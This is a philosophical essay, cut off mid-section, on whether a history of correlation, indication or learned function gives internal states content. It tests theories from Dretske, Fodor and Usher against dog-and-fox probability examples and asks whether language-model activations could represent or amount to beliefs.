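# Whether a history of correlation gives internal states content, and whether artificial systems have beliefs

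## What it means for a state to be about something

Intentionality is the philosopher's term for aboutness. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Despite its name, intentionality isn't specific to intending to do something; hopes, fears and memories have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, with the idea that the mind aims at things as an archer aims at targets. Most things in the world have no intentionality. An iceberg, for example, isn't about anything, although people have beliefs about icebergs (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*).

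Since the 1970s, several philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, have tried to explain what makes a state about something using natural facts: what the state has regularly occurred with, and what evolution or learning kept it for. They had animals and people in mind, but artificial neural networks also have internal states that training has shaped and that regularly occur with things in the world. One can therefore use the same theories to ask whether these states are about anything and whether any of them are beliefs.

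### A dog, a fox and an inner state

Suppose an animal has an inner state, D, a pattern of firing nerve cells that usually occurs when a dog is near. Occasionally a fox triggers D instead, at a distance or in poor light. The obvious interpretation is that D means *there is a dog here*, and that the animal is mistaken when a fox triggers it.

The intentional content (or simply content) of a state is what the state is about or what it presents as being the case. A representation is a state that has content, and it misrepresents if it occurs when its content does not fit how things are. Whether D is in error therefore depends on both its content and what is in the bushes. If D had meant *there is a furry four-legged animal here*, the fox would have made it true. Many philosophers hold that a state which could never misrepresent would not be a representation.

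It is odd that a pattern of firing cells can be right or wrong about anything. A description of the cells' chemistry would not mention dogs, and on the fox occasions there is no dog for D to be related to. Philosophers usually trace this puzzle to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 made "intentional inexistence" the mark of mental phenomena. Crane argues convincingly in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that "inexistence" meant existence *in*, because Brentano held at the time that the object of a thought is literally contained in the act of thinking. Many readers have wrongly taken the phrase to mean that thoughts can have objects that do not exist. Brentano also held that science studies only appearances, such as colours and sounds, so a thought of Pegasus raised no more difficulty for him than a thought of a dog.

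The difficulty appears in remarks that Brentano added in 1911, when he had come to accept that thoughts can be about things outside the mind. If one house is larger than another, both houses exist, but when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". According to Crane, Brentano was never concerned with physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and later philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, read that concern into his work. What is now called Brentano's problem therefore combines the question of how a thought can be about something absent or unreal, which is clearly his, with the question of how a piece of matter can be about anything, which may not be.

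Dennett and Haugeland deny that a belief in Poseidon, who does not exist, is about the idea of Poseidon, which does exist in the believer's mind. Their example is someone who wants a two-ton diamond. She does not want the idea of one, because she already has that. They add that aboutness depends on how its object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler and I sit next to Jones, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler, but I can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. Likewise, D could represent a dog without representing the neighbour's only pet, even if that dog is the neighbour's only pet.

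### Why any content, and why this content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two easily confused questions. The first is why a state has any content at all. A bruise regularly follows a blow, but nobody thinks a bruise can be mistaken about blows, so what does D have that a bruise lacks? The second is why a state has the particular content it does. If D represents something, why does it represent *dog* and not *dog or fox*? Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. And why doesn't D represent the pattern of light that a dog casts on the retina, which comes before D just as reliably?

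Knowing whether a state has content can leave open what that content is, and vice versa. An observer might be sure that D represents something, because the animal relies on it in deciding whether to run, but be unable to say exactly what. Anyone can also pair a system's states with sentences, just as they could pair a weathercock's positions with the days of the week, but the pairing is no reason to think that the states have content. Philosophers have spent most of their effort on what states represent. This does little harm in the study of human thought, since hardly anyone doubts that people think about things, but it is disputed whether a machine's states represent anything at all.

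### Natural meaning cannot be false

*Meaning* (Grice 1957) distinguishes two senses of the word "mean". In the natural sense, certain spots mean measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots didn't mean measles. The usual textbook example is smoke, which means fire in an unspoiled forest. If the smoke comes from a stage machine, it doesn't mean fire, and any error belongs to the person who concludes that there is one. In the nonnatural sense, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. A theory of content could start from natural meaning, but it has to get from there to the nonnatural kind, which allows for error.

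Sentences and thoughts have the same kind of meaning as the bus bell, since they can be false. If foxes sometimes cause D, then D does not naturally mean that a dog is near. At best it naturally means that a dog or a fox is near, and on that reading it is never wrong. A philosopher who wants to explain the content of thought in terms of natural meaning therefore has to explain how thoughts can be false when natural meaning cannot be.

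Grice explained nonnatural meaning in terms of intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience, and intends the effect to come about through the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X with a lover. Mr X would draw the same conclusion if he had found the photograph by accident, so showing it means nothing in this sense. A drawing of the same scene would lead him to that conclusion only if he thought someone was trying to tell him something. This account is plausible for drawings and bus bells, but it cannot also explain how mental states come to be about things, because the intentions and acts of recognition it relies on are already about things.

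### Original and derived content

A state or object has derived content when its content depends on someone interpreting it or using it in a certain way. The sign "%", for example, means *percent* because people agree to use it that way. Original content does not depend on such interpretation or use. Many philosophers take the content of thought to be original because, if all content were derived, each piece would have to get its content from another, and the chain would have no source.

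Dennett and Haugeland use a vending machine to illustrate derived content. In the United States, the machine goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. A worthless slug sometimes puts it into Q too, and its owners count that as a mistake. The machine could then be moved to Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 came from American mints, on the same metal stock as quarters, and are indistinguishable from them to a standard machine. There it is used to accept quarter-balboas, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether Q is correct or mistaken depends on the purposes of the people who own the machine.

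Dennett and Haugeland tell the story to challenge the distinction. They regard the conviction that human minds have a special, original kind of content as a persuasive theme rather than an argument, and they think the most promising course is to give it up. They also ask how long the machine must work in Panama before Q is about balboas, and whether the first balboa it accepts is correctly detected or misidentified as a quarter. Anyone who ties content to history will have to answer the same question about D if its owner moves to a country full of foxes.

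Most of the philosophers in this debate accept the distinction and try to explain original content in naturalistic terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, such an explanation may mention causes, probabilities, physical structure, evolution and learning, but not meaning, reference, interpretation or anyone's intentions, including a designer's purposes. Jerry Fodor summed up the hope in a quip that *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* repeats: "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else". People can talk about beliefs without having that something else in mind, just as they can talk about water without knowing any chemistry.

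### What a heart is for

The biological notion of function looks promising here because it allows for failure without appealing to anyone's purposes. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function and the noise is a by-product. On the historical account of functions, this is because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts now, while the noise played no such part. A thing's historical function is whatever past things of its type did that explains why the type was kept. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends this account for biological traits, where the explanation is natural selection. Others call these "etiological functions" or "selected-effects functions".

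The account allows for malfunction. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood, because its stopping doesn't change what earlier hearts did. Garson's *The Strangeness of Functions* gives the example of a stomach that shuts down after a drug overdose. The stomach still has the function of digesting food, which is why it counts as failing. If a thing's function were whatever it does or is able to do, a thing that lost the ability would also lose the function, and nothing could malfunction. Millikan raises this objection against theories of function that leave out history.

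Philosophers disagree about how far back the relevant history of selection should go. The forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors spread because they were good for flying, but a penguin's flipper is no longer for flight, and a penguin that cannot fly has nothing wrong with it. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a useful trait may not have been selected recently for its use. There may have been no variation to select from, or the variants may have died of something else. For example, birds with feathers less suited to flight might die of cold before they ever tried to fly. Schwartz instead requires that the trait was selected for an effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the same effect has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. Both views correctly imply that penguin flippers are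 not for flight.

If the mechanism behind D was kept because it produced D when dogs were near, then a D set off by a fox is a failure by the mechanism's own standard, even if every cell is working properly and the only problem is the light. This standard is descriptive and doesn't imply that anything ought to happen. The mechanism need not have been kept by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories notes that several philosophers let learning confer functions as well. Without that extension, the account would explain little about most human concepts or about neural networks.

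Having a function is still not enough to give a state content, since a heart has a function but isn't about anything. Tyler Burge also objects that failing to perform a biological function is a practical failure, which is different from being false. He has a point, because an animal that mistakes a fox for something else and flees may live longer as a result. Anyone who explains content by function has to say which functions give a state content, and why failing to perform them counts as error.

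### The states of a neural network

People say that language models know facts, make errors or tell lies. These descriptions presuppose that something in the model has content. Saying that a model knows or lies also seems to presuppose that it has beliefs, which may require more than content.

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. In the simplest networks, a layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes a new list *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), called the layer's activation for that input. The numbers in *W* and *b* are the weights, which the network stores, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Activations, or patterns within them, are therefore the usual candidates for the role that D plays in the animal.

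A language model is a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. In pre-training, the weights start out as random numbers. The model receives a passage of text and assigns some probability *p* to the token that follows. Its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one. A procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After repeating this over an enormous quantity of text, developers adjust the weights further in post-training to favour answers that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness. Nobody writes in a state for dogs at any stage, so if the model has one, training produced it.

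The word "dog" on the screen has derived content because speakers of English use it for dogs. It is harder to say whether the activations have content, since ordinary readers never see or interpret them. One of the two main ways researchers study activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations alone. They might run the model on thousands of passages, half of them about dogs, and fit a formula that takes the activation *h* and returns the probability that the passage was about a dog. If the formula also works on new passages, the activation carries information about the topic. But the rest of the network might not use that information, just as a doctor can read a patient's age from an X-ray even though the patient's body doesn't use that information.

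Researchers intervene to test whether the network uses what the probe has found. They alter the activation in the middle of a run, for example by adding the pattern that the probe associates with dogs, and the later layers then run on the altered activation. If the model's text is then about barking and leads, the pattern affects what the model does. But it may be a pattern for the word "dog" rather than for dogs, and foxes may set it off too.

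## Correlation alone: states that carry information

The simplest explanation of why the state D is about dogs is that dogs cause it. Dennis Stampe began the current debate with a version of this idea in a 1977 paper, *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation*. He was arguing against the older view that a representation resembles what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories gives the example of a photograph of Judy that looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Judy also resembles the photograph as much as it resembles her, but she doesn't represent it.

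Not every cause of a state can be part of its content, because a blow to the head might set off D too. Stampe's answer appeals to normal conditions. Twelve rings mean that a tree was twelve years old when it died only if the weather was normal, since a tree may not grow a ring in a very bad year. Similarly, D might be about whatever causes it in normal conditions, such as good light and an unobstructed view. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) thought that some causal theory was the best hope of explaining mental content, although he spent most of the paper attacking the two that existed. Fred Dretske had developed the more detailed of the two at the University of Wisconsin, where much of the work was going on.

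### Indication

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information passes through a channel. When a fair die lands on three, one of six equally likely outcomes has occurred, so the throw generates log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information. The theory deals in averages over many signals and leaves open what information any one of them carries. Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) points out that there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore kept the conditional probabilities behind the theory and used them to define the content of a single signal:

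*r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. Knowledge is itself about things, so an explanation of content can't use *k*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories gives a version without it. On this version, D indicates that a dog is present if a dog is present and the probability of a dog, given D, is one, as long as certain background conditions hold, which Dretske calls "channel conditions". His later word "indicates" is clearer than "carries the information that", because people now often say that a state carries information about something if it changes its probability at all.

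Indication has several advantages as a basis for content. It needs no interpreter, because the reading on a petrol gauge depends on the petrol whether or not anyone looks at it. It also excludes coincidence. If my phone happened to ring whenever yours did, it still wouldn't indicate that someone was calling you, because its ringing wouldn't depend on your calls. Indication is also fine-grained. A thermometer that reads 72°F indicates the temperature of the room it is in, but not of another room that happens to be 72°F too. If all the spheres in a room happened to be plastic, a state could indicate that something was a sphere without indicating that it was plastic. This is a little like believing that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is, when they are the same person. Dretske concluded that even thermometers have traces of intentionality, and that information was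 "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

The reason to require a probability of one is that, with a lower threshold, a state could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A state could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is hungry, while the probability that it is a hungry dog could still be below 0.9.

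Dretske's second reason is the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A threshold of 0.9 would break this principle. Each step could have a probability of 0.91, but if A never happens without B, the whole chain would have a probability of only 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83, so C would not carry the information that A.

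The third reason is about knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that a ball is red just from knowing that it came from the bag. Dretske thinks you don't have the information that it is red either, and that any threshold below a probability of 1 would be arbitrary.

Many critics found Dretske's demand for probability one too strict. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it was a mistake, though not fatal to Dretske's general plan. In nature, it is very hard to find one state that makes another certain. Dretske replies that we always hold some things fixed when we work out probabilities. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the device, but engineers ignore these possibilities and treat a good voltmeter as reliable. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty, which is true only if we don't count the air molecules.

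The reply is reasonable, but it makes indication depend on what we hold fixed. D indicates dogs if we treat the absence of foxes as a channel condition, but not if foxes are a real possibility, even when a dog is there. Dretske accepts the same result for knowledge. You can't see that it is Jimmy coming through the door, he says, if it might have been his twin Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. He also concedes that the choice of channel conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This may not matter when we judge whether somebody knows something, but it is more of a problem if the choice is supposed to explain why D has one content and not another, since nothing in the animal makes the choice.

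Indication, like Grice's natural meaning, can't be false. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He also admits that indication can't separate properties that go together by law. Anything that indicates water also indicates oxygen atoms, but a child can believe that there is water in the cup without believing anything about oxygen. An account of belief based on indication must therefore explain how a belief can be false and how it can be about one such property without being about the other.

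### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction

It is easiest to see how hard the first gap is to close with numbers. Suppose that a dog is present on 10% of occasions and triggers D on 90% of those. A fox is present on 2% of occasions and triggers D on 30% of those. Dogs and foxes never turn up together, and on the remaining 88% of occasions D fires 0.1% of the time. Then

P(D) = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.001 = 0.09688.

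The probability that a dog is present, given D, is 0.09 / 0.09688, or about 0.93. By Dretske's standard, this is too low for D to indicate a dog. The probability of *dog or fox*, given D, is 0.096 / 0.09688, or about 0.99. Under a looser standard, on which D means whatever is most probable when it occurs, D would mean *dog or fox*, and the animal would be right about the fox.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The probability of "X or Y" can never be lower than the probability of X, so a theory that assigns the most probable content will always assign the disjunction if Y ever triggers the state. Once the disjunction includes every cause of D, its probability is one and D can never misrepresent. Fodor named the disjunction problem, although Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, find its essence in earlier work, including Dretske's.

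Fodor also puts the difficulty in terms of causes alone. Suppose a state's truth condition is whatever condition caused it. A condition can cause a state only if it holds, so any state that gets its truth condition this way is true. Fodor doesn't think this argument is decisive, but he thinks neither Stampe nor Dretske found a way around it.

I think Stampe's appeal to normal conditions fails to explain why D is wrong when a fox triggers it, which happens mainly in poor light. Suppose D means *dog* in good light. At dusk, both dogs and foxes trigger it, so the correlations fit equally well with D meaning *dog* by day and *dog or fox* at dusk, and then the animal would never be wrong. Calling daylight "normal" doesn't rule this out unless there is some reason, which doesn't already assume what D means, for the daytime correlation to fix the content at dusk.

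### Dogs, light and retinas

The distality problem, or problem of distance, is to explain why D represents the dog rather than the light or the retinal pattern that comes between the dog and D. Roche and Sober trace it back at least to David Armstrong in 1968 and to Dretske's 1981 book.

The disjunction problem concerns alternatives at the same point in the causal chain, such as a dog and a fox. The problem of distance concerns earlier and later points in one chain. A theory could solve either problem without solving the other. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't help with distance, because even in the best light dogs act on the animal through its retina. The xerox principle makes the problem of distance worse, because if D indicates the retinal pattern and the pattern indicates the dog, then D indicates both. And if a fox can produce the same pattern, D may indicate the pattern perfectly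 without indicating the dog at all.

### What later statistical theories select

Most later theories give up the demand for probability one. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is possible if a belief's content is whatever correlates positively with it. D raises the probability of a dog from 0.10 to 0.93 but can still occur without one. However, it also raises the probability of a fox from 0.02 to 0.06, and of many other things. Artiga and Sebastián note in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that activity in your light-sensitive cells raises the probability that it is sunny, that you are awake and that the shops are open. A correlational theory therefore needs some way to choose among these correlates.

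Dan Lloyd's proposal in *Simple Minds* (1989) keeps the highest-probability rule but bars artificial combinations of events. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa 1994) describes his example, an imaginary device called Squint that has two light sensors and moves forward only when both fire. Both would fire in response to one light where their fields overlap, or to two separate lights, one in each field. Lloyd says the device represents the single light, because two lights are two events. The proposal may also help with the problem of distance, because the single event that affects both sensors lies outside the device.

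In the dog example, Lloyd's rule would exclude *dog or fox* as an artificial combination. But dogs and foxes belong to the same biological family, the canids. Being a canid is about as natural a property as being a dog, and its probability given D is at least 0.99. The ban on disjunctions therefore works only if no natural category includes both the correct cases and the mistakes.

Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) uses a different comparison. On this theory, a state represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. In this use, the mutual information between a candidate X and D is the logarithm of the ratio

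P(X | D) / P(X) = P(D | X) / P(D).

The left side is how many times more probable X becomes when D occurs. The right side shows that ranking candidates by this ratio is the same as ranking them by how reliably they trigger D, since P(D) is the same for all of them. Foxes are poor triggers, so adding them to dogs lowers the score:

| Candidate | Present on | Triggers D | P(candidate given D) | Ratio to base rate |
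|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2% of occasions | 30% of the time | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10% | 90% | 0.93 | 9.3 |
| Dog or fox | 12% | 80% | 0.99 | 8.3 |
| Well-lit dog | 5% | 100% | 0.52 | 10.3 |

The ratio therefore favours *dog* over *dog or fox*, which is progress because it means D can be wrong about a fox. The ratio still favours *dog* if the animal moves to a country full of foxes. Suppose that dogs are now present on 2% of occasions and foxes on 10%, with everything else unchanged. A fox is then the more probable cause of any given D (0.61 against 0.37), but a dog that is present is still three times as likely to trigger D as a fox that is present.

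As the last row of the table shows, *well-lit dog* scores higher than *dog* if half the dogs are well lit and always trigger D. The method then excludes dogs in poor light from the content, just as it excludes foxes, so the animal would be making a mistake whenever it detected a dog at dusk. Narrowing the content raises the score whenever it leaves out cases where D sometimes fails to fire. Subtracting the base rate instead of dividing by it doesn't help, because *dog or fox* then wins again, by 0.87 to 0.83.

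Usher's second condition compares states with one another. Suppose the animal has D and another state that responds to all mammals. Dogs may set off both, but a dog is more probable given D than given the mammal state, so only D represents dogs. Artiga and Sebastián object that two states can represent the same thing. The visual and auditory parts of a brain may both track the path of a moving object, and Usher's condition would allow only the better of the two to represent it.

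Robert Rupert's 1999 theory applies only to representations of natural kinds. A term in the mind stands for the kind whose members have caused it in the highest proportion of the individual's actual encounters with them. If a state has occurred on four of six encounters with one kind, three of three with a second and one of four with a third, it represents the second, even though the first has caused it more often. Well-lit dogs are presumably not a natural kind, so D can mean *dog* rather than *well-lit dog*. A possible problem, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a small child may think of pigs more reliably when someone asks which animal goes "oink" than when a pig is in front of her. If questions are a natural kind, her representation of pigs would stand for the question.

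Chris Eliasmith's theory considers dependence in both directions, from stimulus to state and from state to stimulus. Its central idea, which Eliasmith (2005) calls the statistical dependence hypothesis, is that the content of a neural response is the set of causally related events on which the response depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions. He adds that the system's own computations must not link the state to what it represents, which is meant to rule out earlier stages of processing in the brain as contents. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations as operations on representations, in which case we must know which states are representations before we can apply the rule. The rule would also fail to exclude light and visible surfaces as contents, since they are outside the brain, and would wrongly exclude other brain states that some states do represent.

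In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms takes the informational content of a signal, such as an alarm call, to be the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities of different states of the world. If each change is measured as the base-two logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the list for D is about +3.2 for a dog, +1.6 for a fox and −6.6 for neither. When a fox triggers D, D misleadingly raises the probability of a dog, but it also rightly raises the probability of a fox. The list is a good description of what an observer could learn from D, but it doesn't tell us whether D is true or false when a fox triggers it, because it doesn't single out a condition that D presents as being the case.

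None of these ways of measuring dependence deals well with distance. Suppose that the retinal pattern makes D more likely, and that the dog affects D only by way of the pattern. Then

P(D | dog) = P(pattern | dog) × P(D | pattern) + P(no pattern | dog) × P(D | no pattern).

P(D | dog) is an average of a higher number, P(D | pattern), and a lower one, P(D | no pattern). It can't exceed the higher number, and it is below that number if dogs sometimes fail to produce the pattern. The pattern then triggers D more reliably than the dog does, and so has the higher ratio.

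A rule that picks whatever is most probable given D can do better here. Dogs produce many different retinal patterns, so a dog may be more probable, given D, than any one of them. But the same rule picks *dog or fox* over *dog*, and it may also pick the disjunction of all the patterns over the dog. Roche and Sober found that none of eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, nor any of 240 combinations of them, could solve both problems. Their test was lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one assignment of probabilities.

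Roche and Sober did find one measure that passes, the square of P(X | D) minus the square of P(X). They don't recommend it, because it looks arbitrary and fails whenever the right cause and the wrong one both raise the probability of the state, as dogs and foxes do in the example. They still think the approach is worth pursuing, and they are right that their result doesn't cover every possible theory. But it is hard to see why a new formula should succeed when the ones that exclude foxes admit retinas, and vice versa.

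Statistical theories also assign some contents that would leave behaviour unexplained. Drone flies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose bees and drone flies are each 60% likely to trigger a state in a predator, and drone flies are more common. Drone flies then cause most occurrences of the state, and if bees looked slightly less like typical bees, drone flies would also be the more reliable trigger. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state still represents bees, because if it represented drone flies, it would be a mystery why the predator avoids harmless food.

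They also object that, on these theories, just killing some bees could change the content of an animal's state. This is a fair objection to theories that use the probability of a bee given the state, but not to a ranking by how reliably each insect triggers the state, because killing bees doesn't change how the predator reacts to the remaining ones. The point about harmless food is stronger because it concerns what the state does for the predator, which no correlation between the state and its causes includes.

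Correlation also does little to explain why D has content when a bruise has none, since one can rank the causes of a bruise as easily as those of D. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that statistical relations can explain misrepresentation without appeal to functions. Even if he is right, something else has to distinguish states that represent from states that merely have causes.

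### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's own 1981 account of error relies on history. He compares brain states to blue ink on a map. A patch of blue means that there is water in a certain place, even if the mapmaker was careless and there is none, because the function of blue ink on maps is to carry that information. People give the ink this function by convention, and Dretske proposes that brain states get theirs through learning.

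Suppose a child is learning what a bird is. Her teacher shows her birds of many colours and shapes, along with things that aren't birds, and tells her when she is right. The teacher also makes sure she sees the examples clearly, so that she receives the information that something is a bird. Eventually some structure in the child's head responds to that information and ignores other information, such as the bird's colour and the direction it is facing. The structure then has its content, and later signals that lack the information can still activate it. If the child now sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief.

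The proposal also handles the case of water and oxygen. Every sample of water in the lessons contains oxygen atoms, but if the child is tested with rust or air, she won't call them water. She has learned to respond to water, or something close to it.

On this proposal, D means *dog* because only dogs triggered it while the animal was learning. When the fox triggers D afterwards, that counts as a mistake. Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and people may go on adjusting their concepts all their lives. This doesn't seem to me a serious problem by itself, since the boundary between learning and later use can be vague and still be real.

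Fodor's other objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, is much more damaging. Suppose the animal meets its first fox the day after its training ends, and the fox triggers D. The same fox would also have triggered D the day before. So the animal had learned to respond to *dog or fox*, and it seemed to have learned *dog* only because it met no foxes during training.

Dretske's own definition supports Fodor here. A coincidence between two telephones doesn't make one indicate the other, because indication has to hold in cases that might easily have arisen as well as in those that did. If foxes might easily have turned up in the lessons, then D never indicated dogs, even if a dog caused every D in that period. Dretske could reply that the teacher kept foxes out, and that their absence was a channel condition of the lessons. But he would then have to explain why the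 conditions of the lessons should fix the content of D later, when foxes are around. Stampe had the same problem with good light and dusk.

A naturalistic theory of content can't appeal to the teacher's intention that the pupil learn about dogs, even though doing so would give the right answer. The teacher could instead bring foxes into the lessons and correct the pupil whenever D occurred in response to one. This need not involve anyone's intentions, because the correction could be an event such as a missed meal. But the difference between dogs and foxes would then depend partly on what follows the pupil's response, not only on what D correlates with. Dretske later moved in this direction, holding that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

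## States recruited by learning because of what they indicate

If a car's petrol gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, it doesn't indicate a full tank, because indication can't be false. But its reading is still wrong, because the gauge's function is to indicate how much petrol there is. Dretske based his second theory of content on this idea in *Misrepresentation* (1986). In this theory, a state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it has the function of indicating.

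A petrol gauge gets its function from the people who make and use it, so its content is derived. To explain original content, Dretske had to find states that have the function of indicating something even though nobody gave it to them. He first looked at the biological needs of a very simple organism. When these didn't yield a definite content, he turned to learning, which is central to his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

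### Bacteria and a bar magnet

Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals (magnetosomes), which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field like a compass needle. The field lines slope, so a bacterium that swims along them heads for the mud, as Frankel explained in *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981). These bacteria generally swim towards magnetic north in the Northern Hemisphere and towards magnetic south in the Southern, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006). Both directions lead down to water with less oxygen, which suits the bacteria. In Dretske's example, they can't survive in oxygen-rich water.

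Suppose someone uses a bar magnet to lead a northern bacterium up to the surface, where it dies. This seems to be a mistake that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Magnetosomes help bacteria survive by directing them to oxygen-free water, so their function is plausibly to indicate where that water is. If so, the state that the bar magnet produces is false. Dretske seemed to have found the example he was looking for of "nature's way of making a mistake".

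Dretske decided that magnetosomes did not give him a clear case of misrepresentation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is just as plausible that their function is to indicate magnetic north, or even local magnetic north (the direction of the field around the bacterium), as that it is to indicate safe water. When a bar magnet changes the local field, the magnetosomes still indicate its direction. On this description, the bacterium represents its surroundings accurately and dies because local north no longer leads to safe water.

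The history of selection doesn't favour either description. Earlier bacteria survived because their magnetosomes lined up with the local field, and because this took them to oxygen-free water. Both facts are part of the same explanation of why bacteria still have magnetosomes. So functions allow for error in general without settling whether this bacterium is in error. This is the problem of distance again, with selection in place of probability. Millikan responds by asking what must be true for the mechanism that uses the state to succeed.

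Real bacteria are more complicated than the example. According to Hussain, the magnetic field only gives them a line to travel along. They compare oxygen levels as they swim and reverse if there is too much oxygen. Since this second sense also helps them find oxygen-free water, it is less likely that the magnetosomes alone represent it. But this also suggests a way to develop the example, since an organism with two ways of finding the same thing may be harder to describe in terms of nearby stimuli.

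### Many routes to one snake

Dretske accepted that an organism with a single detector has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". Garson quotes this in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* and defends Dretske's next step with the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Either stimulus produces the same inner state, R. It would be arbitrary to say that R represents the sound, because R also occurs when the rat sees a silent snake, and equally arbitrary to say that it represents the image on the retina. The obvious candidate is the snake, which produces both the sound and the image.

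However, R might represent *snake-sound or snake-image*. Similarly, if the bacterium could also find oxygen-free water by sensing the dark, its state might represent *local magnetic north or reduced light*. Extra senses lengthen the list of nearby stimuli but don't rule out that the state represents one or another of them.

Dretske's solution was to consider animals that can learn new signs of the same thing. If the kangaroo rat learns that a certain smell goes with rattlesnakes, the smell will produce R too, and next year the rat may learn another sign. Each new sign makes any earlier list of the nearby stimuli that produce R incomplete. So if R has a single content throughout the rat's life, that content can be *rattlesnake* but not a list of such stimuli.

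Barry Loewer, Dennett and Neander have questioned parts of this solution. One difficulty is that it assumes R's content stays the same. The list of stimuli that can produce R is finite at any moment, so perhaps R represents the current list and its content changes whenever the rat learns a new sign.

Garson thinks Dretske made himself vulnerable here by speaking of content that doesn't vary over time. On Garson's view, R never represents a list, even for a moment, because contents follow functions. The mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning adds, and no mechanism in the species has the function of producing R in response to sound, image and smell in particular.

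This is an improvement, but it seems to allow another content that is just as close to the rat, namely *one of the stimuli that learning has linked to R*. This description fits every sign the rat will ever use without mentioning snakes. The best reply is probably that this description leaves out why learning linked those stimuli to R. Learning added the smell to these stimuli because the smell came with snakes, but it also came with danger and with a certain kind of reptile. Learning may therefore give a reason to prefer distant contents to nearby ones without showing which distant content is right.

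Peter Schulte has proposed a different solution that doesn't depend on learning. As a tennis ball comes towards you, its image on your retina grows, but the ball doesn't seem to grow. This is because your visual system has a constancy mechanism, which produces the same state in response to many different retinal images. According to Schulte, a perceptual state produced in this way represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. The ball's size is less disjunctive than a long list of retinal images, so it is the better candidate.

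Garson objects that constancy mechanisms are only one way for many stimuli to lead to one state, and that Schulte's argument for them supports Dretske's more general condition equally well. He also finds the ban on disjunctive contents ad hoc. Garson says Dretske needs no such rule because some animals can in fact keep learning new signs. Schulte has since replied, defending his solution.

Garson is right that Dretske's condition is more general, since R can depend on several senses, while the usual examples of constancy involve only one. But Schulte set out to explain only sensory perception, and Dretske's solution has a serious drawback there. It implies that if an animal's vision never acquires new signs, its visual states can't represent anything at a distance, however well they track the sizes of things.

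### Training a rat to press a bar

*Explaining Behavior* gives a fuller account of how learning confers functions. Stich illustrates it with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar can release food. Pressing works only when a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state, C, that indicates that the light is on, but at first C doesn't tend to make the rat press the bar.

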